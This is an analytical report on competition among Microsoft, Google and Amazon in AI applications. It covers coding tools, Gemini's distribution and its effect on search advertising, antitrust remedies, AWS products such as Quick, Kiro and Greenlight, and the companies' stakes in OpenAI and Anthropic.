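A model maker also has lower costs than a company that buys access to its models. Suppose a month of heavy use costs $100 at Anthropic's public prices, but Anthropic spends only $50 running the model. Microsoft would have to charge $100 to break even on that customer, while Anthropic could charge $60 and make a profit. OpenAI includes Codex in ChatGPT subscriptions, so it can compete with Microsoft by bundling, as Microsoft did against Slack. Microsoft's licence to run OpenAI's models in its own data centres reduces its cost disadvantage on those models, but it buys Claude from a competitor.

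Many programmers blamed pricing that made heavy use expensive. In the summer of 2025 GitHub began limiting requests to its more advanced models and charging for each extra one. Cursor tightened its plans at about the same time and later apologised for how it did so. But Anthropic imposed weekly limits on Claude Code that August, and its growth continued. Copilot's revenue rose after usage-based billing arrived, so a mass departure of heavy users seems unlikely. Pricing may have driven some of them away, especially those paying for themselves, but it was probably more a result of the cost disadvantage than a separate cause.

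Early access to OpenAI's models gave Microsoft a head start with Copilot, but the advantage shrank once OpenAI sold comparable models to everyone, including Anysphere. Relying on OpenAI became a weakness in 2024, when the model many programmers wanted came from a company that Copilot did not yet work with. Microsoft fixed this by letting Copilot users choose among models, but it now pays two suppliers that compete with it for the same programmers. Anysphere has the same problem and, like Microsoft, has responded by building its own coding model, Composer, which it released in October 2025.

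## Google: Gemini in Search, Android and Workspace

Google is the only one of the four hyperscalers that has a large cloud business, its own AI chips, a leading model and several products with billions of users. If those assets are enough to win in AI applications, Google should be winning. Its researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. But OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google didn't release its own chatbot, Bard, until March 2023. Google renamed Bard Gemini in February 2024, and the name now covers both the assistant and the models behind it.

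### Gemini's users and ChatGPT's

Google counts people who use the Gemini app at least once a month, while OpenAI counts people who use ChatGPT at least once a week, which is a stricter measure. If half of Gemini's monthly users open it in a given week, a billion monthly users would be 500 million weekly users.

| Date | Gemini app, monthly users | ChatGPT, weekly users |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Not published | 100 million |
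| August 2024 | Not published | 200 million |
| March 2025 | 350 million | 500 million |
| July–August 2025 | 450 million | 700 million |
| October 2025 | 650 million | 800 million |
| February 2026 | Over 750 million | Over 900 million |
| July 2026 | 950 million | 1 billion |
| September–October 2026 | Over 1 billion | 1.2 billion |

The companies announced most of these figures themselves, but the Gemini figure for March 2025 comes from evidence in the US antitrust case over Google's search engine. Google's lawyers also showed an internal estimate there that Gemini had about 35 million daily users, a tenth of its monthly users, while ChatGPT had about 160 million, or 27% of its 600 million monthly users.

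Gemini users have become more active since then. Pichai (2026) said in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that daily users had tripled in a year. Monthly users roughly doubled in that time, so the share of them who open the app on a given day rose by about 40%. But Google has not published the number of daily users, and Rijo (2026) notes in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that the company does not disclose its paid AI subscribers or the app's revenue either.

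ChatGPT's growth slowed in early 2026 and then recovered. According to the Korean news report *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성* (문, 2026), OpenAI missed an internal target of one billion users by the end of 2025 because of competition from Google and Anthropic. OpenAI then added 200 million users in two months. By December more than 100 million users, about one in 12 weekly users, were paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which cites Bloomberg.

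Two outside firms have each used a single method to compare Gemini with ChatGPT. The research firm Sensor Tower put ChatGPT at 1.1 billion monthly users in May 2026 and Gemini at 662 million, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. Google announced 900 million for Gemini that month, perhaps because it counts some use inside Android that outsiders cannot see. Comscore, which measures online audiences, estimated shares of the prompts that Americans typed into seven assistants. Gemini's share rose from 17% in January to 30% in June, while ChatGPT's fell from 70% to 50%. Although Comscore did not publish its sample sizes, both estimates put Gemini at about three-fifths of ChatGPT's size, well below what the companies' own totals suggest.

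### How Google puts Gemini in front of people

Default placement means putting a product where users come across it without choosing it. Google does this in four places, of which the search page reaches the most people.

In May 2024 Google began showing AI Overviews, short answers that a Gemini model writes from web pages, above the ordinary links. By October 2025 they reached more than two billion users, according to moomoo's *Alphabet Q3 2025 earnings conference call*. AI Mode, which Google opened to all American users in May 2025, replaces the list of links with a conversation. Google tested a button for it in the homepage search bar that June, and in December it tested a way for phone users to move straight from an Overview into AI Mode. By July 2026 Google had merged the two, and AI Mode had more than a billion monthly users.

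Google offers no setting to turn off AI answers in Search, so users who want only links have to pick the "Web" filter, according to *Is AI Mode doomed?* (Rijo, 2026). At the end of October 2026, one person reported that the AI Mode button had vanished from a browser session. Google did not comment, but it extended advertising in AI Mode to ten more countries that same week, so a retreat from AI Mode looks unlikely.

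Google's Chrome browser handles roughly two-thirds of the world's web browsing. In September 2025 Google gave American desktop users a Gemini button in Chrome without requiring a subscription. The assistant can read the open page and compare several tabs. Google also let people start AI Mode from the address bar, where they already type their searches.

On Android phones, Google is replacing its older voice helper, Google Assistant, with Gemini, so the same button or spoken command opens Gemini instead. A Google executive testified in April 2025 that the company had been paying Samsung since January to preinstall Gemini on its phones, with a fixed monthly sum per device and a share of advertising revenue. Apple agreed in January 2026 to base the models behind a new version of Siri on Gemini. That deal brings Google's model to iPhone users, but through Siri rather than a Google application.

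The fourth place is Workspace, which includes Gmail and Docs. Until January 2025 a company on the Business Standard plan paid $12 per person a month and could add Gemini for $20 more. Google then stopped selling the add-on, put Gemini into the plan and raised the price to $14. Existing customers began paying the new price that March, whether or not they wanted Gemini.

A firm of 200 people now pays Google $4,800 a year more than before. Adding Microsoft's Copilot Business at its list price of $21 per user per month would cost the same firm $50,400 a year. But Google collects its extra $2 a month from every user. Google would have had to sell the $20 add-on to 10% of seats to raise as much, and Microsoft had reached less than 7% with Copilot by July 2026. Because every user now has access, Google would lose money on the change if the average user consumed more than $2 of computing power a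 month.

### People who chose Gemini and people who met it

The count of two billion AI Overviews users measures how many people search with Google and is almost no evidence of whether they like the answers. Use of AI Mode is better evidence because people have to tap to enter it, though Google has made that very easy. Opening the Gemini app is a clearer choice, except on phones where the power button opens it. Paid subscriptions would be the strongest evidence, but Google does not publish the number.

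Defaults influence which products people use. In its ruling against Google, the US court found that Microsoft's search engine, Bing, handled about 80% of searches in Microsoft's browser, Edge, where it is the default, but only about 6% of all US searches. Some Edge users may prefer Microsoft's products, but probably not enough to explain a gap that wide.

Defaults alone did not make Gemini popular. Google had Search, Chrome and Android throughout 2023 and 2024, but in October 2024 Gemini still had only about nine million daily users, by Google's estimate, against 90 million for ChatGPT. Its fastest growth came after Google released an image editor nicknamed Nano Banana in August 2025, and was mostly due to people choosing Gemini. Monthly users rose from 450 million to 650 million in one quarter. In September Gemini also reached the top of Apple's US download chart for iPhones, where Google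 controls no default and people had to look for the app.

On 9 October 2026 Google limited free accounts to Flash-Lite, the smallest Gemini model in the app, and removed their access to the two stronger ones. Gemini 4 Argon, released four days later, is available to consumers only on paid plans. If Gemini's usage holds up, default placement will look more important than it did in 2025, because the free app will have kept its users with a weaker model.

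OpenAI has no comparable default placement, although Apple has let Siri pass some questions to ChatGPT since late 2024. Nearly all of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users therefore sought it out.

### What AI answers do to search advertising

Advertising brings in about 64% of Alphabet's revenue, and Search is the largest part of that. Search revenue depends on the number of searches, the share that lead to an ad click and the price of each click. An AI answer can satisfy the user before they click anything, so Google's new product can take sales from its old one, a problem called cannibalisation.

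If an ordinary search earned 10 cents on average and an AI Mode search earned 5, moving a fifth of searches to AI Mode would cut revenue by 10%. The total number of searches would then have to grow by 11% to make up the loss. Arrow's argument about monopolists applies to Google more closely than to any of the other three, because a successful AI answer partly replaces profit Google already earns.

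Google went ahead because people could get AI answers elsewhere. Eddy Cue, an Apple executive, testified in May 2025 that searches in Apple's browser had fallen the month before for the first time, and he blamed AI. In November 2026, OpenAI's Adam Fry said that ChatGPT was handling about a fifth as many "search-like" queries as Google (Schwartz, 2026, *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*). OpenAI has not explained the comparison, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*.

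The claim looks generous. Google said in 2025 that it handles more than five trillion searches a year, or about 14 billion a day, so a fifth would be 2.7 billion a day. ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion messages a day in total in mid-2025. At the same rate per person, its 1.2 billion users would now send about 4.3 billion, and nearly two-thirds of those would have to be search-like for the claim to hold. A study by OpenAI and academic economists found that 24% of ChatGPT messages were requests for information in June 2025. Either people now use ChatGPT much more than they did, or OpenAI defines search-like messages very broadly.

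The first two years of AI answers did no visible harm to Google's Search revenue. Revenue growth sped up for four quarters in a row before it slowed.

| Quarter | Growth in Search revenue over a year earlier |
|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | 10% |
| April–June 2025 | 12% |
| July–September 2025 | 15% |
| October–December 2025 | 17% |
| January–March 2026 | 19% |
| April–June 2026 | 17% |
| July–September 2026 | 12% |

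The number of searches grew faster in the last quarter than at any time in five years, although Google did not give the rate. Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, told analysts that AI Mode earns less than ordinary search and that this contributed to the slowdown. Abu-Fadel (2026) cautions in *Alphabet shares fall 12.6% as AI Mode monetization trails traditional search* that it was one of several factors. David Wagner, a fund manager quoted by Huamani (2026) in *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading*, said that investors who worry about AI "cannibalizing the franchise" need to see Search growth speed up.

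If Search had kept growing at 17%, it would have brought in about $2.8 billion more in the quarter, or $11 billion a year. That is more than 25% of the $41 billion in yearly revenue that $200 billion of capital spending needs if servers last six years. Google Cloud's quarterly revenue grew by $15.6 billion from a year earlier, which hides the shortfall for now.

Google expects the gap in earnings to narrow. Pichai says the company builds the experience first, "followed by monetization". It is introducing ads that appear during longer conversations. Searches in AI Mode are also three times as long as ordinary ones, which could give advertisers more information about what the person wants. Pichai said in July that an AI Mode answer cost Google less than at any time since launch. A similar gap appeared when Search moved to phones, where ads at first earned less than ads on computers.

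### Studies of lost clicks

Most research on AI answers measures clicks to websites. Those clicks earn Google nothing directly, so a loss there hurts publishers first.

The Pew Research Center (2025) recorded the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. Of their 68,879 Google searches, 18% produced an AI summary. People clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits with a summary and 15% of visits without one, and they clicked a link inside the summary in 1% of visits that had one. They stopped browsing after 26% of visits with a summary and 16% of those without. Google objected to the method, and Pew's comparison does mix different kinds of search, because summaries appear mostly on questions, and a person who asks a simple question may not have clicked anything anyway.

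Ahrefs, which sells search marketing software, compared how often people clicked the top result for 150,000 search phrases with an AI Overview and 150,000 without. It estimated the loss of clicks at 34.5% in April 2025 and updated that to 58% in February 2026. Both groups consisted mainly of requests for information, which makes the comparison fairer than Pew's.

*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) comes closer to measuring cause and effect. Because Google introduced AI Overviews at different times in different countries and languages, the study could compare English Wikipedia articles with versions of the same articles in Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese, whose readers did not yet see the summaries. Across 161,382 article pairs, the summaries cut daily traffic to the English articles by about 15%. The estimate is lower than Ahrefs'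 partly because it covers all traffic to an article, including visits that did not start with a search.

Paid clicks matter more for Google's revenue, but there is less evidence about them. Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, followed 3,119 search phrases for 42 clients. For phrases with an AI Overview, the share of views that led to an ad click fell from 19.7% in June 2024 to 6.3% in September 2025. The phrases were again requests for information, on which Google shows few ads, and one agency's clients are not typical of all advertisers.

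Google's total ad clicks still rose 8% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo's report on the company's filing. Since revenue rose 12%, the average price of a click must have risen about 4%. More searches and higher prices per click have so far made up for the clicks lost to AI answers. Google says its AI features send "billions of clicks to websites every week", but it handles nearly 100 billion searches a week.

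### Court orders and European rules

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search by paying companies such as Apple and Samsung to make it the default. Google paid $26.3 billion for such placements in 2021. The Justice Department asked him to make Google sell Chrome and stop the payments. By the time he ruled on remedies in September 2025, ChatGPT had become a serious rival. "The emergence of GenAI changed the course of this case," he wrote, and he refused both requests.

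Mehta's order covers the Gemini app by name, although the original case was about search. Google may not sign exclusive contracts for distributing Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or Gemini. It cannot require a phone maker to install Gemini in return for Android's app store, or tie payments for one of these products to the placement of another. Phone makers must also be free to offer rival AI assistants. Google has to give some of its search data to qualified competitors, which can include AI companies. The order lasts six years, and in December 2025 he limited default contracts, including those for AI apps, to one year.

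Under the order, Google can still pay Samsung to install Gemini, but OpenAI can bid for the same phones every year. The order restricts placement inside Google's own products much less, so Google can still put AI Mode on the search page and a Gemini button in Chrome, the places where most people encounter its AI. Nobody on Alphabet's earnings call that October mentioned the ruling, while "AI" came up more than 90 times, according to AdExchanger's *Google shakes off its troubles and outperforms on revenue yet again*.

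Google appealed in January 2026 and asked the court to delay the data sharing during the appeal. The Justice Department and a group of states also appealed in February, seeking tougher remedies.

European law places more requirements on Google's own products. Since March 2024, the Digital Markets Act, which sets rules for the largest online platforms, has required Google to let European users choose a search engine and browser on new Android phones. This requirement did not cover AI assistants. In January 2026 the European Commission opened two proceedings, each due to take six months, to specify what else the law requires. One concerned giving rival AI services the same access to Android features as Gemini, such as the ability to start when the user speaks. The other concerned sharing search data, including whether chatbot companies could receive it.

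In December 2025, the Commission had also opened an antitrust investigation into whether Google uses publishers' material for AI answers on unfair terms. In Britain, the CMA gave Google's search business "strategic market status" in October 2025. The decision covered AI Overviews and AI Mode but not the Gemini app.

### Where Google still trails

Google leads in AI answers to searches, and its chat assistant has moved from a distant second place to a close second. It is further behind among businesses, at least in Ramp's count of paying firms. Pichai said in July that nearly 90% of the 100 largest American companies used Gemini Enterprise, Google's platform for building and managing AI agents. A company counts as a user under that measure even if only one team has tried it.

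Google lags most clearly in coding. It released its coding tool, Antigravity, in November 2025, a few months after hiring the leaders of the coding startup Windsurf. Antigravity is growing and had 2.4 million weekly users by July 2026, but the developer surveys suggest that Google is not among the two companies that dominate enterprise spending on coding. Dependence on a model supplier may explain why Microsoft and Cursor lag, but it cannot explain Google's lag, because Google makes its own models. However, Google profits from Claude Code through its stake in Anthropic.

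Having its own model gives Google the same advantages over Microsoft that Anthropic has in coding. The lower cost of each answer makes it easier to give AI to billions of searchers and to add Gemini to Workspace for $2. But developing the model is a large fixed cost. Google's shared spending on AI research rose 71% to $7.7 billion in the third quarter, an annual rate of about $31 billion. That is nearly three times what 30 million Microsoft 365 Copilot seats would bring in each year at full price. Google can spread the cost over Search, Workspace and cloud customers. By October, the models it sells to developers were processing nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, more than four times as many as a year earlier.

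Microsoft's experience suggests that distribution mattered more than access to a good model in consumer products. Microsoft put an OpenAI model into Bing in February 2023, before Google had released Bard, and Google still kept about 90% of the world's searches. Microsoft has no phone operating system and far fewer people use its browser than Chrome, so it had fewer places to put the technology. Amazon has its own models but no product like Search or Chrome to put them in.

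Google's distribution changed little from 2023 to 2026, and the Gemini app grew mainly after the models improved. Default placement didn't help much until the product was good, but then it helped the app spread faster than a startup's could have. Google's own models probably explain most of its recovery since 2025 but less of its advantage over Microsoft, which comes mainly from Search, Chrome and Android.

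## Amazon: the largest spender and its attempts at applications

Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion on capital projects in 2026, more than Microsoft, Alphabet or Meta. But it has no dominant office suite, search engine or phone operating system to attach an AI assistant to. Most people know Amazon as a shop, and its business customers are mainly the technical departments that rent computing from AWS. Hof (2026) writes in *AWS reinvents the cloud for its newest customers* that people have seen Amazon, "sometimes correctly", as falling behind in generative AI.

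### From Q to Quick

AWS began selling CodeWhisperer, a tool that completed lines of code, in April 2023, ten months after GitHub Copilot went on sale. Companies paid $19 per person a month, the same price as GitHub's business plan. In November 2023, a year after ChatGPT appeared, AWS announced an assistant called Amazon Q. Within days, the newsletter Platformer reported that Amazon employees had warned internally that Q gave made-up answers. Amazon described their messages as ordinary feedback on a product in preview.

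Q went on sale in April 2024 as two products. Q Developer absorbed CodeWhisperer and kept its $19 price. Q Business answered questions from a company's own documents and cost $20 per person a month, or $3 for a basic version. The full version was a third cheaper than Microsoft 365 Copilot, but people used it mostly in its own window, while Copilot was built into Word and Outlook.

In October 2025 AWS launched Quick Suite, now called Quick, which combined this kind of assistant with QuickSight, its tool for charts and data analysis. Quick cost $20 or $40 per person a month, plus $250 a month for each customer account. The account fee added $1.25 per person for a firm of 200 but $25 per person for a team of ten, more than the cheaper subscription. This discouraged the small trials through which Slack, Cursor and ChatGPT entered companies.

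### Kiro

AWS previewed Kiro, its coding agent and editor, in July 2025 and released it fully that November. Like Cursor, it is built on the public source code of Microsoft's VS Code. Kiro first turns a programmer's request into a written specification of what the software must do, how it will work and which tasks remain. The programmer corrects the specification before Kiro's agents write the code. For small fixes, this takes longer than asking for the change directly, but it leaves a record that large companies can review.

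Kiro has a free plan and launched with paid plans at $20, $40 and $200 a month, each with a fixed number of credits for AI work. In October 2025 Amazon said that more than 100,000 developers had joined in the first days of the preview and that the number had more than doubled since. Four months later, Cursor had more than a million daily users. Comparing these figures makes Kiro look more widely used than it is, because Amazon's count includes people who tried it only once.

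Amazon's own engineers are the most obvious users of Kiro. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Amazon had told them to prefer Kiro and would not support any more outside coding tools. The following February, Business Insider reported that engineers were pressing for wider permission to use Claude Code, which AWS customers can run through Bedrock, Amazon's service for using models from many developers. Demand for a rival tool among Amazon's own engineers is a bad sign for Kiro's chances with programmers who can choose freely, although Kiro has kept changing since then.

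### Alexa+

Alexa gives Amazon something close to default placement, at least in the home. In February 2025, Amazon said that people had more than 600 million Alexa devices and announced Alexa+, a version that runs on large language models and can hold a conversation or book a service. Alexa+ was free with Prime, Amazon's membership scheme, and cost $19.99 a month without it. Prime cost $14.99 a month in the United States, so hardly anyone had a reason to buy Alexa+ alone.

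Amazon opened Alexa+ to everyone in the United States in February 2026. During the long preview, it had counted "millions" of people with access, a figure that reflects how many invitations it had sent more than how often people used the assistant.

Amazon says more than 400 million customers used its shopping assistant, Alexa for Shopping, in the year to September 2026, and that interactions rose nearly sixfold (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*). The assistant appears in Amazon's own store, much as AI Overviews appear in Google's search results, and a customer who asks it one question in a year counts as a user. It makes money by selling goods, so it is useful to Amazon, but its usage is weak evidence that people would choose an Amazon assistant for anything else.

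### The office suite and agent controls of late 2026

On 30 November 2026, at the start of AWS's re:Invent conference, Amazon added documents, spreadsheets and presentations to Quick. Reuters' *Amazon's AWS Adds Tools To Quick Productivity Software To Rival Google, Microsoft* (2026) describes the move as more direct competition with Google and Microsoft. AWS has begun releasing Quick Docs and plans to preview Quick Sheets and Quick Slides in January, according to Millward's *AWS Expands Amazon Quick With AI-Native Apps, Industry Tools* (2026).

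In *AWS Quick's new AI-native productivity tools transform how work gets done*, Thakkar (2026), the Amazon vice-president responsible for Quick, writes that agents work in the same file as people, with their own cursor, and can leave comments or make tracked edits. If a salesperson records a new deal in the company's customer database, Quick can suggest the matching change to the finance team's forecast. Quick Sheets supports more than 500 common functions, so staff can keep their formulas. Quick's named customers include 3M, Allianz and BMW, but they were using it before the office tools existed.

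Microsoft and Google put AI into office software that people already use, while Amazon is adding office software to Quick, its AI workspace. Dotson (2026) argues in *AWS introduces AI-native office suite and Kiro integration for Quick* that competition among the three will increasingly depend on where people begin their working day. At a press briefing, Swami Sivasubramanian, who runs AWS's work on agents, called Quick a "new kind of productivity suite" (Kelly, 2026, *AWS Quick*).

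For now, most office workers start in a Microsoft or Google inbox. Russell Jukes of the IT services company DXC, which uses Quick, told Millward that an employee writing an email might use Copilot and turn to Quick's tools only when already working in Quick. AWS and HP plan to offer Quick next year on some of HP's AI PCs, which would do part of the computing themselves. That could introduce Quick to people who never looked for it, though only on certain new HP computers.

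Amazon also connected Quick to Kiro. A product manager reading customer complaints in Quick can turn them into a specification for Kiro's agents, and a programmer in Kiro can ask Quick for the business background. Microsoft and Google have similar products, so the link is unlikely to win customers by itself, but it gives Amazon a way to introduce users of each product to the other.

The other group of products controls agents instead of doing office work. Greenlight uses automated reasoning to keep agents within set limits, according to a Chinese-language release from AWS (亚马逊云科技). Automated reasoning expresses a rule as a logical formula and proves whether an action satisfies it, whereas a second AI model could only estimate this. If a company requires a manager's approval for refunds above $500, such a system can stop an agent from refunding $600 without it. The proof covers only the rule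 as written, so a badly written rule can still allow bad actions.

Greenlight joins AgentCore, Amazon's service for running agents, which tens of thousands of customers use. Customers deployed twice as many agents on AgentCore in the third quarter of 2026 as in the previous three quarters combined. These products suit Amazon better than a word processor does because their buyers are technical departments that already deal with AWS.

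### Contracts, data and a choice of models

AWS's contracts give its applications a modest advantage. Large customers often promise to spend a minimum amount with AWS over several years in return for a discount, and they owe the difference if they fall short. A firm that has promised $10 million for the year but is on course to use $9 million must pay the last $1 million anyway. That money would buy a $20-a-month assistant for about 4,000 people for a year at no extra cost. The firm also avoids approving a new supplier and handling another bill.

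But customers can meet part of these commitments, typically up to a quarter of the total, by buying other companies' software, including rival products, on AWS Marketplace. The firm in the example could spend its spare $1 million on an outside coding tool, and AWS would collect a listing fee of about 3%, or $30,000, plus whatever the tool's maker pays for hosting. In December AWS began letting AI agents buy software there. The contract keeps spending inside AWS's billing system but does little to favour Amazon's own applications.

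AWS also sells through more than 140,000 partner firms, and Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS re:Invent 2026 Wrap-Up* that it is increasing their marketing funding. Microsoft's partners helped spread Teams in a similar way, although they were adding it to a suite their clients already had.

Amazon's most valuable asset for AI may be the data that customers already keep in its cloud. Jassy told analysts in October 2025 that the "preponderance" of companies' data and workloads sit in AWS, and that this is partly why they want to run AI there (Stratechery, *Amazon Earnings, AWS and OpenAI, Did Amazon Solve Groceries?*). That data is largely databases, transaction records and the files behind companies' own software, but most companies keep their email, calendars and documents with Microsoft or Google. Amazon's Quick has to reach those through connections that Microsoft and Google control, so any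 British rules that make Microsoft's software easier to connect to would help Amazon too.

Bedrock shows Amazon's strategy most clearly. In the third quarter of 2026 Amazon added OpenAI's GPT-6 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and several Chinese models. Customers can switch between them while keeping the same security settings and bill. Jassy forecasts comparable models, each able to handle at least 95% of workloads. He pointed to TensorFlow, Google's software for building AI models, which people expected to dominate until PyTorch overtook it.

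Bedrock's token volume grew nearly 17-fold in a year, while Fortune 500 companies' spending on it grew nearly sevenfold. If other customers' spending grew at the same rate, the average price of a token fell by about 60%. If volume keeps rising this fast, falling prices hurt a company that sells a single model more than one that sells access to many.

### The case for remaining a supplier

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, is growing faster as it gets larger. Its sales rose 20% in the third quarter of 2025, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). Amazon then reported growth of 24% in the fourth quarter and 28%, 37% and 39% in the first three quarters of 2026. Jassy forecasts growth of more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, and annual sales above $1 trillion within five to ten years. From its current rate of $184 billion a year, AWS would need to grow about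 40% a year to reach $1 trillion in five years, or 18% a year to reach it in ten.

Applications look small beside this. AWS sold about $13 billion more in the third quarter than a year earlier, or $52 billion at an annual rate. To bring in that much at $20 per person a month, Quick would need 217 million paid seats, nearly half as many as Microsoft 365 has. AWS earned $17.8 billion of Amazon's $28.1 billion operating profit in the quarter, so a failed office suite would barely affect the company's accounts, and the same might be true of a moderately successful one.

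Demand appears to exceed what Amazon can supply. Jassy said in July that even $220 billion of spending would not provide enough capacity for this year's demand (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period*). He has an incentive to say this because he is defending a record budget, but signed contracts support his claim. 鲍 reports that customers had committed to $578 billion of future AWS spending by the end of September, up from $200 billion a year earlier. That is more than three years of sales at the current rate, although a few AI developers account for much of it. While chips are this scarce, Amazon gives up rental income on each one it uses for Quick or Kiro.

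Jassy also argues that AI brings in ordinary cloud business, in what he calls a flywheel. A company moves its data and software to AWS, then runs AI models close to that data because moving large amounts of it is slow and costly. The models need storage, networking and conventional processors for further training and for the tools that agents use. An agent that fixes software, for example, needs a machine to run the tests and somewhere to keep the results. The extra revenue pays for better services, which attract more customers. Furrier (2026), in *AWS CEO Matt Garman reveals the next cloud platform shift*, reports that Garman sees agents as the cloud's new customers.

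The flywheel is plausible and consistent with AWS's growth, but AI companies renting chips in bulk would produce the same growth without it. One way to distinguish the two explanations is to compare how fast spending on ordinary services rises among customers who adopt AI and among similar customers who do not, though adopters may be growing faster for other reasons.

Amazon's ownership of its buildings and chips strengthens the case for concentrating on supply. Jassy said that cloud companies that rent capacity from smaller GPU providers earn operating margins about 35 percentage points lower than those that own data centres or lease them for the long term. A drop that large would cut AWS's margin from 39% to 4%. Amazon also plans to sell its Trainium chips for use outside AWS by the end of 2027. Its 2026 purchase of DuckLabs fits the same approach, since it lets customers query data across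 AWS's analytics services without moving the data.

### When the supplier's customers own the users

A supplier can lose bargaining power if a few of its customers control the relationship with users. When a programmer subscribes to Claude Code, Anthropic knows who the programmer is, sets the price and decides which data centre does the work. Most users don't know or care whether that data centre belongs to Amazon. Anthropic already uses three clouds and is developing its own data centres, so it can move new work to whichever offers the best terms.

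Suppose a user pays Anthropic $100 a month and Anthropic pays AWS $50 of that for computing. At AWS's average margin, Amazon makes a profit of $19.50. If Anthropic is large enough to negotiate a 10% discount, it pays $45 while Amazon's costs stay at $30.50, so Amazon's profit falls by about a quarter, to $14.50. Thousands of small customers could not demand such a discount.

Some of Amazon's cloud customers are also building products closer to its own. In the same period as the Quick launch, Anthropic released test versions of Claude Whiteboards, which resembles Word, and Claude Sheets, a spreadsheet. Amazon has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it would share in their success, but it has no such stake in most of the other software companies that rent its computers. OpenAI also powers Bedrock Managed Agents, an AWS service for building agents, which Amazon released in public preview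 in the third quarter.

Scarce capacity protects Amazon for now, because another customer would quickly take whatever Anthropic gave up. The risk grows if supply catches up with demand, which Amazon's spending plans for 2027 would help bring about. Interchangeable models would help Amazon, since users could change models without leaving AWS, and the open-weight model that AWS announced at re:Invent gives them one more alternative to Anthropic and OpenAI. But coding offers the best evidence that the risk is real. People there have become attached to the whole tool, and Claude Code gained users even while Copilot and Cursor were selling the same Claude models.

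### AWS's earlier business applications

AWS tried to sell software to office workers long before generative AI. The prices below are from around each product's launch.

| Product | Launch | Purpose | Price per person per month | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorkDocs | 2014 | Storing and sharing files | $5 | AWS closed it in April 2025 |
| WorkMail | 2015 (preview) | Email and calendars | $4 | Never seriously challenged Outlook or Gmail |
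| QuickSight | 2016 | Charts and data analysis | From $9 | Became part of Quick in 2025 |
| Chime | 2017 | Video meetings and chat | Up to $15 | AWS closed it in February 2026 |
| Connect | 2017 | Customer-service call centres | None (charged by use) | Passed $1 billion in annualised revenue in 2025 |

WorkMail was cheap and worked with Outlook, but a company gained little by moving its email and still had to get Word and Excel elsewhere. Chime went on sale a month before Teams, which Office customers got free. Chime's full version cost up to $15 and did not connect to the documents most companies used. Low prices and a huge cloud business did not help either product, because the people who chose office software were seldom the people who chose AWS.

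QuickSight and Connect lasted because they were related to the rest of AWS. QuickSight could read data that customers already kept in AWS, although Microsoft's Power BI remained far more widely used. Connect let a company open a call centre without buying telephone equipment and pay by the minute, much as it already paid for servers. Its buyers ran call centres and could compare the cost per call.

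On this record, Quick Docs is the least likely to succeed, because people would have to leave tools they already share with colleagues. Millward reports that the investment bank William Blair also expects adoption to take time because Microsoft and Google are so entrenched. Quick's data analysis has better prospects, and Greenlight and AgentCore have the best, because they serve the department that already buys from AWS. Kiro has the right buyers too, but it faces much stronger competition than Connect did. In a Morgan Stanley survey, 60% of companies had added a coding model while keeping their existing ones, so companies could still adopt Kiro alongside Claude Code.

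Five products are a small sample, and none of them could do the work for the user. If people start delegating documents to an agent instead of writing them, the habits that protected Outlook and Word will matter less. An early test will be whether Amazon renews its Microsoft 365 licences once Quick has its own documents, spreadsheets and slides. Business Insider reported in 2023 that Amazon had agreed to buy more than a million of these licences over five years.

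## Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic: sharing in applications made by others

Amazon's private investments gained $62.9 billion in value between January and September 2026, mostly from its stake in Anthropic, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*. Quick and Kiro cannot have earned anything close to that. Anthropic makes Claude Code, which Amazon's engineers had asked to use.

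Microsoft, Amazon and Google have each invested in a model lab, a company that develops leading AI models. The cloud company pays cash for shares or notes, which are loans that can convert into shares. The lab promises to spend a minimum amount on the investor's cloud. The investor can usually sell the lab's models to its own cloud customers, and Microsoft also receives a percentage of OpenAI's revenue.

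### Current holdings

Anthropic listed its shares in an initial public offering (IPO) on 19 November 2026, so its main contracts and shareholders now appear in public filings. For OpenAI, the best evidence is Microsoft's accounts for the year to June 2026. CentrumXP's Polish report *Microsoft wyjawia, ile zarobił na partnerstwie z OpenAI* summarises them.

| | Microsoft in OpenAI | Amazon in Anthropic | Google in Anthropic |
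|---|---|---|---|
| Stake | About 27% | 14.6% | 13.4% |
| Money invested | $11.9bn of $13bn promised | About $18bn | About $33bn |
| Value of stake | $135bn (October 2025) | $161bn (IPO price) | $147bn (IPO price) |
| Lab's cloud commitment | $250bn of additional Azure services | At least $110bn, May 2026 to April 2036 | At least $121.3bn, April 2026 to July 2033 |

The value given for Microsoft's stake is from OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025 and is out of date. At the IPO price of $83 a share, Amazon and Google together had a paper gain of about $260 billion on the $51 billion they had invested.

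Amazon got the better terms because it invested early. The notes it bought in 2023 and 2024 convert into shares at about $2.09 or $5.05 each, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026), so a dollar invested at the lower price was worth about $40 at the IPO price. Amazon has converted only some of the notes, and converting the rest would raise its stake to 23.6% and add shares worth about $128 billion. Its agreement limits conversion to a 12% holding unless Amazon waives the limit, and Amazon chose not to. Since Amazon already has 14.6%, the agreement presumably counts the shares differently.

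None of these Anthropic shares carries a vote. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of the company's non-voting stock as mainly strategic business partners. The shares gain a vote only when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. Anthropic's seven founders hold 50.1% of the vote on most matters through a single special share, and an independent trust elects a majority of the board.

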